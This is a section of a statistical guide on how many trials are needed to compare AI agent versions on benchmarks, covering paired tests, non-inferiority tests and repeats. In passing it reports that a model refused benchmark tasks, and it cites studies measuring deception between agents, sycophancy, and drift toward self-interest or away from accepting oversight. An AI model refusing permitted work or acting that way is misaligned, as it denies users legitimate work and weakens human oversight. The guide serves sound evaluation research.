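Δ = z₁₋α/₂ × σ√(2/n) + z₁₋β × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of trials per version:

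n = 2σ²(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / Δ²

For 80% power, z₁₋β is 0.84, so the sum in brackets is 2.80 and its square is 7.85. Detecting a 2-point difference takes 2 × 2.25 × 7.85 / 4 = 8.8 runs per version, which rounds up to 9. On a 500-task suite, that is 9,000 attempts across both versions. A 1-point difference takes 36 runs per version, or 36,000 attempts.

The factor of 2 accounts for noise in both versions. The squared bracket depends on the chosen error rates and grows fairly slowly as they are tightened. Going from 80% to 90% power adds 34% to n, and tightening α from 0.05 to 0.01 adds 49%. The ratio σ²/Δ² matters much more. Doubling σ quadruples n, and so does halving Δ. At the usual α of 0.05 and 80% power, n is roughly 16σ²/Δ².

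The sample sizes in *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, follow the same inverse-square law. An agent with an advantage of 0.008 over the market consensus on the benchmark's scale would need about 2,200 predictions to demonstrate it, and one with an advantage of 0.003 would need 15,500. The second advantage is 2.7 times smaller, so it takes about seven times as many predictions to demonstrate.

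A developer with a fixed budget can turn the formula around to find the smallest difference that the test will detect with 80% power:

Δ = 2.8 × σ√(2/n)

One suite run per version can detect a difference of 5.9 points, and three runs can detect 3.4.

### Required runs for coding agents, and the t correction

Bjarnason and colleagues used this formula to calculate how many suite runs a comparison of coding agents needs at 80% power, given the smallest, median and largest standard deviations from their experiments. The first four columns below come from their table, and the last two show what happens when the developer has to estimate σ from the test's own runs.

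| Difference (points) | σ (points) | Runs per version, α = 0.05 | Runs per version, α = 0.01 | Power of a t-test with the α = 0.05 runs | Runs a t-test needs, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 8 | 12 | 76% | 9 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 36 | 53 | just under 80% | 37 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 51 | 76 | 79% | 52 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 3 | 36% | 4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 9 | 14 | 76% | 10 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 13 | 19 | 78% | 14 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | not possible | 2 |
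| 5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 45% | 3 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 3 | 4 | 72% | 4 |

The table's large entries are about right, but its small ones are too low. Bjarnason and colleagues describe a t-test, but they treat σ as known and take their thresholds from the normal distribution. A real t-test estimates σ from the scores it compares. With only two runs per version, a version's scores may be almost equal by chance, which makes the noise look tiny and the difference look large by comparison. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, the t-test therefore requires a difference of 4.30 estimated standard errors instead of 1.96. A developer who follows the table and runs each version twice to find a 5-point difference has a 45% chance of finding it. A third run of each version raises the chance to 86%.

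The corrected formula replaces the normal values with values from the t distribution, which depend on the number of runs through the 2n − 2 degrees of freedom:

n ≥ 2σ²(t₁₋α/₂,₂ₙ₋₂ + t₁₋β,₂ₙ₋₂)² / Δ²

Because n is on both sides of the inequality, the developer tries successive values until it holds. For the 2-point difference, n = 9 gives 10.02 on the right, which is too large, and n = 10 gives 9.88, which passes. A shortcut is to add z₁₋α/₂²/4, or about one run per version, to the unrounded normal answer. This works well for about eight runs or more. Below that it can give too few runs, so it's better to compute the power directly.

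When the data are a single set of differences, the correction adds about two trials instead of one. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), for example, models wrote a harness for playing the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games and then revised it twice, and each sequence of writing and revision yielded one before-and-after difference. Detecting gains of 3, 5 and 10 points requires 124, 45 and 12 sequences by the normal formula, and 126, 47 and 14 by the exact t calculation.

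A developer with a long record of suite runs may reasonably treat σ as known and use the normal formula, even with one run per version. But this assumes that the new version is as noisy as the old one, and the developer can't check this from a single run. An estimate of σ from a short pilot is less safe to treat as known, because it can be far too low. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier work that prefers Welch's t-test, which allows the two versions to have different standard deviations.

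The formula also assumes that suite scores are roughly normal. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this for each of their twelve agent configurations, and one failed at the 5% level. Even if all twelve sets of scores were normal, at least one would fail 46% of the time, so this failure is no cause for concern. They acknowledge, however, that ten runs per configuration are too few to detect anything but large departures from normality.

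### Comparing success rates

Many teams test an agent on individual scenarios and count how often it succeeds. The trial is then a single attempt, and the success rate p determines its variance, p(1 − p). The two versions have different variances if their rates differ, so the formula needs two noise terms. For a one-sided test,

n = [z₁₋α√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₁₋β√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

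p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The first square root describes the noise when both versions have the same rate, which determines the threshold. The second describes the noise when the rates differ, which determines the power.

Suppose a customer-support agent handles a refund correctly 90% of the time, and the developer wants to catch a fall to 80%. With a one-sided α of 0.05 and 90% power, the developer needs to run 217 attempts per version. Detecting a 10-point fall from 55% to 45%, where pass/fail noise is highest, would take 427 attempts per version.

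This formula requires independent attempts that all have the same chance of success. It fits repeated attempts at one task, or single attempts at tasks drawn at random from a large population. It overstates the number of attempts needed on a fixed suite. For a two-sided test to detect a rise from 34% to 36% with 80% power, the formula gives about 8,900 attempts per version, but nine runs of the suite need only 4,500. Fewer are needed because the variance between tasks adds no noise when the suite is fixed.

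Some studies express the difference as Cohen's h, which is 2 arcsin√p₁ − 2 arcsin√p₂. On this scale the noise is about the same at every success rate, so each group needs 2(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)²/h² trials. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that detecting an h of 0.20 takes 393 responses per group. The study had 200 per group for each model, enough to detect an h of 0.28, which corresponds to a fall from 90% to 80% or from 64% to 50%.

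Changes in the rate of a rare failure take especially many trials to detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) considers a model whose rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after fine-tuning. Although the rate more than doubles, detecting the rise with 80% power takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Kaplan asked each question in six paraphrases, and the correlation between answers to the same question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. At worst, each model would therefore need around 12,000 replies.

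### Reusing a stored baseline

Developers often test only the candidate and compare it with results they already have for the current version. If they know the baseline exactly, only the candidate contributes noise, and the 2 disappears from the formula. The running example then needs 5 runs of the candidate instead of 9 runs of each version. For the refund scenario, the corresponding formula is

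n = [z₁₋α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₁₋β√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is the known baseline rate. It gives 102 attempts, compared with 434 when the developer runs both versions.

In practice, a stored baseline is an average of m earlier runs, and its noise remains in every later comparison. The standard error of the difference is σ√(1/n + 1/m) for n candidate runs. With 10 stored runs, detecting a 2-point difference takes 8 candidate runs. With 4 stored runs, no number of candidate runs will detect that difference with 80% power. With a single stored run, the smallest detectable difference stays above 4.2 points however many times the developer runs the candidate.

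These savings depend on nothing else having changed since the baseline was measured. If a server update has since lowered every score by 1 point, comparing five runs of an identical agent with an exactly known baseline would produce a false alarm 32% of the time instead of 5%. Fifty runs would make a false alarm almost certain.

Changes of this size are common. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluations used documented and matching configurations, and recommends spreading runs across different times and days. In Kaplan's study, measurements of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, so most of the study's comparisons ran the two models side by side. Repairing a suite can shift scores even more. When Buchanan and colleagues fixed the faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, scores rose by up to 12 points across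 19 agents. The ranking barely changed, so the old results remained useful for ranking agents, but not as a baseline for a new agent.

A developer may not be able to tell whether a commercial model has changed. In the ARC-AGI-3 study, one harness scored 53.56 in a single run in August 2026 and averaged 47.97 over nine runs in September. Every recorded setting was identical, but the provider could have changed the model without notice. Chance could also explain the gap, since runs this noisy would differ by at least that much about one time in five. The harness had also shown the largest gain of the three tested with its model at that effort setting, so its August score was probably lucky. When the researchers later compared original and revised harnesses, they made new runs of both instead of relying on the August scores.

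Terminal-Bench's version numbers now indicate which old results developers can reuse. If the first number changes, because of new tasks or different resource limits, developers must rerun their agents. If the second changes, the saved attempts are still valid but need regrading. If the third changes, old results can be reused as they are. The version numbers don't track changes to the model or the servers.

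Scores published by others are the riskiest baselines. Epoch AI ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and got a mean score of 55%, with a margin of 3 points, while Anthropic had reported 65%. Epoch attributes the gap to different evaluation settings and notes that published scores often come without the prompt and temperature used. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that none of eight papers on agent benchmarks fully specified the software image used for evaluation, though only one auditor scored the papers.

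A few fresh baseline runs offer limited protection against drift. Comparing three new runs with a well-measured old average gives 80% power to detect drift only if it is at least 2.4 points. If the comparison matters, the developer should run a full set of new trials for both versions.

### Showing that nothing got worse

Release tests often aim to show that a cheaper model or a rewritten prompt does no harm. A nonsignificant difference does not show this, because the test can miss a real drop. If a team releases the candidate whenever the difference is not significant, running fewer trials makes it more likely to release a worse version. For example, if the candidate is truly 2 points worse and the developer runs each version three times with σ = 1.5, the test misses the drop 63% of the time, compared with 84% for single runs.

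*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which the true loss is 0.20, the tolerated loss is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that releases the model unless the data prove excessive harm would release it 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a rule that requires proof of acceptable performance.

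Checking that the observed drop is small doesn't help much either. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulated a release rule that accepts a candidate whose observed pass rate is at most 3 points below the baseline's. With 20 to 200 test items, the rule accepted 29% to 42% of candidates that had truly regressed. The paper's own statistical rule still accepted 22% to 35%.

The standard solution is a non-inferiority test, which reverses the burden of proof. The developer chooses a margin M, the largest loss that would be acceptable, and the null hypothesis becomes that the candidate is worse by at least M. The developer releases the candidate only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its change in score lies above −M. If the versions are in fact equally good, the number of runs per version is

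n = 2σ²(z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² / M²

For a 2-point margin, a one-sided α of 0.05 and 80% power, this gives 7 suite runs per version, or 8 with the t correction. If the candidate is really half a point worse, only 1.5 points of the margin remain, and the requirement rises to 13 runs. A developer who expects a cheaper model to score slightly lower should plan for the larger number.

The t correction also matters here when there are very few trials. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) ran non-inferiority tests on image generators with five training seeds. The lower bound of its 95% interval lay 2.776 standard errors below the estimate instead of the normal distribution's 1.96, which made the interval 42% wider.

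The margin has to be above zero, because no finite amount of testing can prove that a noisy agent hasn't got worse at all. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), on agents that process credit applications, allows a new version to get up to 0.5% of previously correct cases wrong, since noise alone can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The image-generation study set its margin at half the benefit of an established method, or at twice the standard error if that was larger. The first part of this rule is sensible, but the second allows a larger decline when the measurement is noisier, which is hard to justify for a release test.

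A non-inferiority test can fail because it is too small. *Stateful CARS* (2026) tested whether agents that follow certified policies remain as useful as before. It set a margin of 0.10 on the reward scale in advance and used 15 tasks. Four of six variants failed because their intervals were wider than the margin. The paper estimates that a proper test would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks.

Sometimes a large change in either direction is a problem, for instance when a team replaces its inference software and wants the agent to behave as before. An equivalence test must then rule out both a loss of M and a gain of M. The usual method is two one-sided tests at 5% each, which is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −M and M. If the two versions are equal, the normal formula gives 10 suite runs per version for a margin of 2 points and 80% power.

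For example, in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) fixed an equivalence bound of ±0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale before the experiment. Paired scores had a standard deviation of 0.84, so 220 prompts gave an interval of about ±0.11. Compressing the model's weights to 4 bits passed the equivalence test, but compressing them to 3 bits did not.

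The study of disposition drift followed in October 2026 and looked for changes in tendencies such as self-interest and acceptance of human oversight. Kaplan used ±5 percentage points as a reference bound but states that it was not fixed before the measurements. A researcher who picks a bound after seeing the data can choose one just wide enough to pass. Kaplan partly avoids this by reporting the smallest range around zero that contains each 90% interval, so readers can apply their own limit. For a model fine-tuned on medical advice that was 75% harmful, that range was ±3 points on the self-interest questions when the model reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave the aligned answer 30 points less often than one fine-tuned on correct advice only, so equivalence in one configuration does not establish equivalence in another.

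### Testing many scenarios at once

A team that tests 50 scenarios separately at α = 0.05 should expect 2.5 false alarms even if the new version is identical to the old one. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests. Each of the 50 scenarios is then tested at 0.001, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The two-sided z value rises from 1.96 to 3.29 and n grows by a factor of 2.2, so a comparison that needed 9 suite runs would need 20. This factor rises slowly with the number of tests, from 1.7 for ten tests to 3.1 for a thousand.

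But this factor applies to the number of trials per scenario, and splitting a suite into scenarios has already made each test much noisier. In the refund example, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% with 90% power would take 485 attempts per version after the correction, up from 217. Fifty such scenarios would take more than 24,000 attempts per version. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which measures persuasion and deception between agents, planned 40 or 100 repeats for each combination of models and environment. At a success rate near 50%, 100 repeats per condition can detect only differences of about 20 points or more, before any correction. The study therefore also pooled its results over 18 pairs of models.

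Pooling is often the best solution. A team can choose one overall comparison in advance as the main test, and use the results for individual scenarios only to decide what to investigate further. The sycophancy study did this and applied no Bonferroni correction, which is reasonable as long as nobody later presents a striking result for one scenario as if it had been the main test.

The correction is also unnecessary when the candidate has to pass every scenario. Zhang and colleagues show that a non-inferiority test at level α on each group of examples is then enough, because a candidate that is harmful in one group can be released only if it passes that group's test. Applying Bonferroni to tests that look for harm makes a harmful release more likely, because each test then requires stronger evidence to flag harm. In their simulation, a candidate exceeded the tolerated loss of 2 points by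 0.2 points in one of 32 groups. Bonferroni-corrected tests for harm let it through 99.7% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the non-inferiority tests.

Requiring a candidate to pass every test lowers power. If a good candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of 50 independent tests, it has almost no chance of passing all 50. To pass them all with 80% probability, it needs a 99.6% chance on each, which takes almost three times as many trials per scenario. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on models that recognise handwritten digits, it kept the old model every time because the tests lacked power.

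Trying many candidates on the same data creates another multiple-testing problem. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations with 100 harmful candidates, a rule that released any candidate passing an uncorrected test released a harmful one 97.5% of the time. Dividing α by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. A team that tries dozens of prompts should either apply this correction or choose a prompt on one set of data and test it on another.

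### When each trial is a training run

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies the same formula to methods for training agents and calls this a "variance budget". Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by rewarding successful attempts, and two training runs that differ only in their random seed produce models of different quality. In Verma's experiments, scores had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds. Detecting a 5-point improvement with 80% power therefore takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point improvement takes 44, and a 2-point improvement takes 99. The t correction adds one seed to each figure.

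Verma warns that the seed count should be calculated only from the spread between independent training runs. Using the fluctuation of the score during one training run, or the sampling error from a limited number of test questions, would give a meaningless count. The right σ depends on the claim. To find out which of two finished models is better, a developer can run both repeatedly on the suite and use the run-to-run variance σ². A claim that one training method is better than another has to hold for models trained with new seeds, so each trial must be a complete training run.

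Lowering the variance can be more efficient than adding seeds. One of Verma's configurations, which stored the model's weights in 4 bits, had about a third of the standard deviation of the 16-bit version. Since n is proportional to σ², it needed about 7 seeds instead of 56.

The book is less careful about very small samples. It describes a 5-point gain as defensible with three seeds in a caption, but in the table below, three seeds are only "suggestive" and 16 are required. If σ is 5 points, three seeds per method would detect a 5-point gain less than a quarter of the time.

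The ARC-AGI-3 study used such a design, and each trial was a complete sequence of writing and revising a harness. Its 27 trials cost at least $18,129. Scores rose by 2.8 points on average, but the study had 80% power only for gains of about 6.7 points or more. Detecting a 3-point gain would take 126 trials and cost about $85,000. Evaluating every existing harness ten times instead of once would add about $145,000 and help much less, because most of the variation came from differences between the harnesses.

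### How many trials laboratories and benchmark operators report

Most papers on agents run each task once, according to Bjarnason and colleagues. Laboratories and benchmark operators often run each task several times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 averages most coding scores over five trials, as Digital Applied (2026) reports, but takes competitors' scores from the competitors' own publications. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and its maintainers retire a task when all the latest models solve it five times out of five, which suggests that each model attempts each task five times. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) counts 267 results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, or three for each of 89 tasks.

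The table below converts these numbers into detectable differences, assuming a two-sided α of 0.05, 80% power, equal numbers of runs for both agents, and the running example's within-task variance of 0.1125.

| Practice | Tasks | Attempts per task | Smallest detectable difference (points) | Attempts per task needed for 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run on SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1 | 5.9 | 9 |
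| Anthropic, on SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 5 | 2.7 | 9 |
| Vals AI, on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 3 | 8.1 | 50 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 5 | 7.3 | 67 |

Claude Fable 5 solved 95% of SWE-bench Verified, and its run-to-run standard deviation is probably closer to 0.7 points, in which case five runs per agent could detect a difference of about 1.2 points. Fable 5.1 scored 85% in the Vals AI test, and at that score three attempts per task could detect a difference of roughly 6 points. The way an operator scores refusals can change the result by just as much. Vals AI used other Claude models as a fallback when Fable 5.1 refused a task, and counting those tasks as failures lowered the score from 85.0% to 79.0%.

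Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and 8 times on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the number of repeats for each of its evaluations. Readers also need to know what the error bars mean. Epoch's extend one standard error in each direction. If two models have error bars of equal length that just touch, their scores differ by 1.4 standard errors of the difference. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 16% of the time if the models were equally good.

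Repeated training runs are rarer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) examined 42 papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found evidence of repeated training in 1 of 15 papers on reasoning and 9 of 27 on agents and related settings. In the other 32 papers, an improvement of 2 or 3 points is weak evidence for a training method unless its results vary far less between seeds than Verma's did.

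Some agent studies plan their sample size. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) allocated 50 sessions to each condition and used simulation to estimate its power to detect changes in adherence. Power was at least 98% for a 15-point change and between 70% and 99% for a 10-point change, depending on the factor. With 50 single pass/fail attempts per condition, a study could detect only a change of about 28 points at a success rate near 50%. This study could detect smaller changes because each session produced about ten functions to score, and its statistical model allowed for functions from the same session being related.

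## Using the same tasks for both versions, and choosing between more tasks and more repeats

The same tasks are usually hard for both versions of an agent. If a developer runs both versions on the same tasks and subtracts the results task by task, which statisticians call pairing, the shared difficulty cancels and the comparison becomes more precise without extra attempts. Pairing also affects the choice between more tasks and more repeats, because repeated attempts improve the precision of a paired comparison far more than that of a single version's score.

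### Subtracting the results task by task

Suppose the current version solves task i with probability p_Ai and the candidate solves it with probability p_Bi. The true change on that task is d_i = p_Bi − p_Ai. After R attempts by each version, the developer observes

D_i = (candidate's success rate on task i) − (current version's success rate on task i)

D_i varies between tasks for two reasons. The true change may vary, since a new prompt can help on some tasks and hurt on others. Let ω² be the variance of d_i across tasks. The attempts also add run-to-run noise. If the two versions have within-task variances w₁ and w₂, this noise has an average variance of (w₁ + w₂)/R. Averaging over N independently drawn tasks divides the sum by N:

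variance of the paired difference = (ω² + (w₁ + w₂)/R) / N

The between-task variance σ_b² no longer appears on its own. A task that both versions solve 90% of the time and a task that both solve 10% of the time both have a true change of zero. If both versions have the same σ_b² and their success chances correlate at r across tasks, then ω² = 2σ_b²(1 − r), which shrinks as the versions become more alike.

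In the running example, w is 0.1125 for each version. Nobody has measured ω² for that agent, so we assume it is 0.02. It would have that value if an update made 5 of the 500 tasks go from never solved to always solved, made another 5 go from always solved to never solved, and left the rest unchanged. This implies a correlation of 0.91. With one attempt per task, the smallest difference the developer can detect with 80% power is 2.8 × √(0.245/500), or 6.2 points. With an unpaired analysis, which treats the two sets of tasks as separate random samples, the smallest detectable difference is 8.4 points.

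| Tasks | Attempts per task, each version | Unpaired (points) | Paired (points) | Paired, claim limited to these tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 8.4 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 500 | unlimited | 5.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

The last column leaves out ω², because task-to-task variation in the true change is not noise if the claim covers only the tasks in the suite. It agrees with the earlier formula for suite runs, whose σ of 1.5 points already excluded differences in task difficulty. With one attempt per task, the smallest detectable change is 5.9 points for the suite alone and only slightly larger, 6.2 points, for the whole population of similar tasks. The two claims differ more in the number of attempts they need when the change is smaller. Detecting a 2-point change takes 9 attempts at each of the 500 tasks for the suite alone, but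 42 for the population. With only those 500 tasks, a 1.5-point change in the population cannot be detected with 80% power, however many times each task is repeated.

With a single attempt per task, D_i can only be −1, 0 or 1, and the comparison depends only on the tasks that one version solved and the other failed. McNemar's test counts how many of these each version solved, divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum, and indicates a change if the result exceeds 1.96. In the example, about 122 of the 500 tasks would have different outcomes even if the versions were equally good on average, so the split would have to be at least 72 to 50 to indicate a change. Two runs of an unchanged version differ on about 112 tasks, so a list of tasks that "broke" after an update is mostly noise.

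When there are several attempts per task, the developer should average each version's attempts on a task, then take one difference per task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives an example with five tasks and three repeats per configuration. Averaging left five differences and 4 degrees of freedom, and the t statistic of 2.41 was below the required 2.776. Treating all 15 repeats as separate pairs would have lowered the requirement to 2.145, even though there were still only five tasks.

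Pairing applies to tasks, not to individual attempts. Giving both versions the same random seed doesn't make their noise cancel, because once their texts differ by a token, the seed no longer produces matching choices.

### Miller's formulas for language models

The statistics of pairing are much older than language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, worked them out for model evaluations, treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a large unseen pool. Solving the variance formula for the number of tasks gives

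N = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × (ω² + w₁/R₁ + w₂/R₂) / Δ²

The two versions can have different numbers of attempts per task, R₁ and R₂, which is useful for a team with a stored baseline. If the current version already has ten attempts at each of the 500 tasks, a single run of the candidate can detect a difference of 4.8 points instead of 6.2, provided the environment hasn't changed since.

Miller recommends pairing wherever possible and calls the reduction in variance "free". The paper's worked example has 198 questions, with success chances spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models. Miller calculates that collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. However, the paper mistakenly uses 1/9 for ω². Two sets of success chances that each have variance 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5 give 2 × 1/12 × 0.5 =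 1/12. With the right value, the detectable difference falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points, so pairing and repetition both help slightly more than Miller says.

The same error affects the paper's advice that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions. Miller assumes a 3-point difference and models without run-to-run noise, which gives 969 questions. The corrected figure is 727. But agents do have run-to-run noise. With one answer per question and the within-question variance from Miller's other example, the requirement is about 3,600 questions.

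Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to avoid running repeats. In a true/false test where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, temperature 0 removes the run-to-run variance but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Repeats can reduce only the run-to-run variance.

### How much pairing has gained in practice

Wang measured these quantities for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half need to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Either pairing or averaging many answers per problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. To be detectable with 80% power, a difference must be about 1.4 times as large as these significance thresholds.

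The gain can be larger when the two versions are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, on SWE-bench Verified. The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero with one attempt per task, and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints of each run. The standard error due to the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that due to run-to-run noise. On MATH500, a mathematics test, this ratio was typically below one half in comparisons between different finished models.

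In the running example, a ratio of one sixth would give an ω² of about 0.006, and the smallest difference detectable with unlimited repeats would be 1.0 point. A ratio of one half would give an ω² of 0.056 and raise that limit to 3.0 points. The assumed 0.02 is reasonable for planning because it lies between these values, but ω² depends on the change under test, so a bug fix in one tool will not have the same ω² as a switch to another company's model.

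Estimating ω² takes at least two attempts per task by each version:

estimate of ω² = (variance of D_i across tasks) − (estimate of w₁ + estimate of w₂)/R

The subtraction matters even more here than for a single version, because ω² is often much smaller than the noise. With five attempts per task in the running example, the variance of D_i would be 0.065, over three times the true ω². When Wang left out the subtraction with five answers to each MATH500 question, the estimate was off by about 70% even with 2,000 questions.

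For published results with only one attempt per task, Wang estimates the standard error of the paired difference by applying the binomial formula to one model's score, which is usually close. For an agent that solves 34% of 500 tasks, this gives 2.1 points, while the full formula gives 2.2. A reader can therefore judge a gap between two leaderboard entries without seeing their results on individual tasks, as long as the entries have similar scores and neither is an unusual system.

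Which kind of noise is larger depends on temperature. In paired comparisons on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, run-to-run noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and noise from the choice of questions dominated at 0.2, while total noise stayed about the same. Repeats therefore help more at higher temperatures, where most agents run.

Wang cautions that with enough repeats, a difference of 60% against 61% on every question becomes highly statistically significant, even if it is too small to matter. Wang also warns that the average can be the wrong measure. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average, 50% against 10%, but the first will eventually solve every problem if it can retry many times and a reliable checker is available. This matters for coding agents that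 retry until the tests pass.

### Related tasks and software

The variance formula assumes that the changes on different tasks are independent. Coding suites often take many tasks from the same repository, and an update that breaks the agent's handling of one project can affect all of its tasks together. Miller's version of the standard error for this case adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

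standard error = (1/N) × √( Σ_groups ( Σ_tasks in group (D_i − D̄) )² )

D̄ is the average difference over all tasks. If deviations within a group tend to have the same sign, they cancel less in this average, and its standard error grows. For single-model scores, Miller found that grouping made the standard error three times larger on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

The formula needs a fair number of groups, and coding suites often have few. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, built a paired test for suites with few groups while developing an agent on a small Gemma model. The test groups the differences between the two versions by repository and repeatedly flips the signs of whole groups at random, to estimate how large a difference would arise if the change did nothing. Nguyen then simulated a release rule that combined this test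 with several other conditions. With 200 tasks from 20 repositories, the rule accepted a candidate with a 5.2-point gain spread evenly about 90% of the time. When the gain was confined to four repositories, the rule accepted the candidate 25% of the time. Dropping the worst tasks after seeing the results made the rule accept a useless candidate 41% of the time, compared with at most 0.5% when all tasks were kept.

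That last result shows why it is risky to save money by skipping tasks with predictable outcomes. The unchanged agent attempted 128 of Nguyen's tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 and always solved 10, so all of the observed run-to-run noise came from the other 35. Repeating only those 35 would be much cheaper, but both versions should attempt every task at least once, because a better candidate might solve some of the 83 and a worse one might fail some of the 10. A team that wants to concentrate its repeats should use earlier data to choose which tasks to repeat, and weight every task equally in the final score.

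Nguyen's three attempts to improve the agent also show why a promising result should be retested on new tasks. Each candidate came out ahead in a first screening, by 1.0 to 6.2 points. On new tasks, the changes were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points. The 4.10-point gain had a one-sided p-value of 0.04, which missed the rule's threshold of 0.025.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that covers most of this analysis, using a table of results by task, model and attempt. Its comparison function provides a confidence interval and a choice of McNemar's test or a permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the task differences. A separate function handles repeated attempts or related tasks by resampling whole groups. The quick sample-size formula ignores pairing, so it overestimates the number of tasks needed. A simulation option accepts a correlation between the models,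 though Chandrahas describes this setting as only indicative.

These tools can pair results only when the score for each question is available. Chandrahas reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Only the overall scores were public, so the analysis had to be unpaired. Three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant, though some might have been with paired data.

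### What repeats can do for a single score

A benchmark that reports each model's score separately gets no help from pairing, and the between-task variance remains in full. Zhou and colleagues used their 15,840 LeetCode programs to measure how much repetition can achieve in that case. Unlimited repeats remove only the within-task part of the variance, so they can reduce the total at most by a factor of

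ceiling = 1 + w/σ_b²

Excluding two models with inconsistent settings, the median ceiling was 1.34, for a median intraclass correlation of 0.744. Since the width of a confidence interval depends on the square root of the variance, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model with the noisiest answers. Even with five runs and a paired analysis, 12 of the 15 gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were too small to resolve.

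Zhou and colleagues then added costs. Let c_p be the cost of adding one problem to the benchmark and c_g the cost of one attempt. A budget B pays for N = B/(c_p + R × c_g) problems, and the variance is then proportional to

(σ_b² + w/R) × (c_p + R × c_g)

More repeats reduce the first factor but leave money for fewer problems. The best compromise is

R* = √( (w × c_p) / (σ_b² × c_g) )

If problems cost nothing, one attempt at each is best. With the median variances from the study, the optimal number of attempts per problem is R* = 0.53 × √(c_p/c_g), where c_p is the cost of a new problem and c_g the cost of an attempt. Five attempts are therefore optimal when a new problem costs as much as 88 attempts. A second attempt is worthwhile only when a problem costs more than about 7 attempts. Zhou and colleagues give a threshold of 3.5, but that figure allows fractional attempts. Five attempts would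 still be close to optimal if the cost estimate were wrong. The interval would be only 1.3% wider than the optimum if problems were ten times more expensive than assumed, and 9% wider if they were ten times cheaper.

They conclude that the main reason to repeat tasks is to find out how large the two variances are. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*. They consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, but a budget of only 1,100 outputs. If all five runs of every task agree, one run per task gives the same score as all five, but an evaluator who has seen only one run of each task can't know that the runs agree and has to report a wide interval. They therefore run every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, and use the number of disagreements to narrow the interval. On LiveCodeBench, another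 coding test, their intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. Uniform sampling is a fairly weak baseline, since it would miss nearly a quarter of the tasks.

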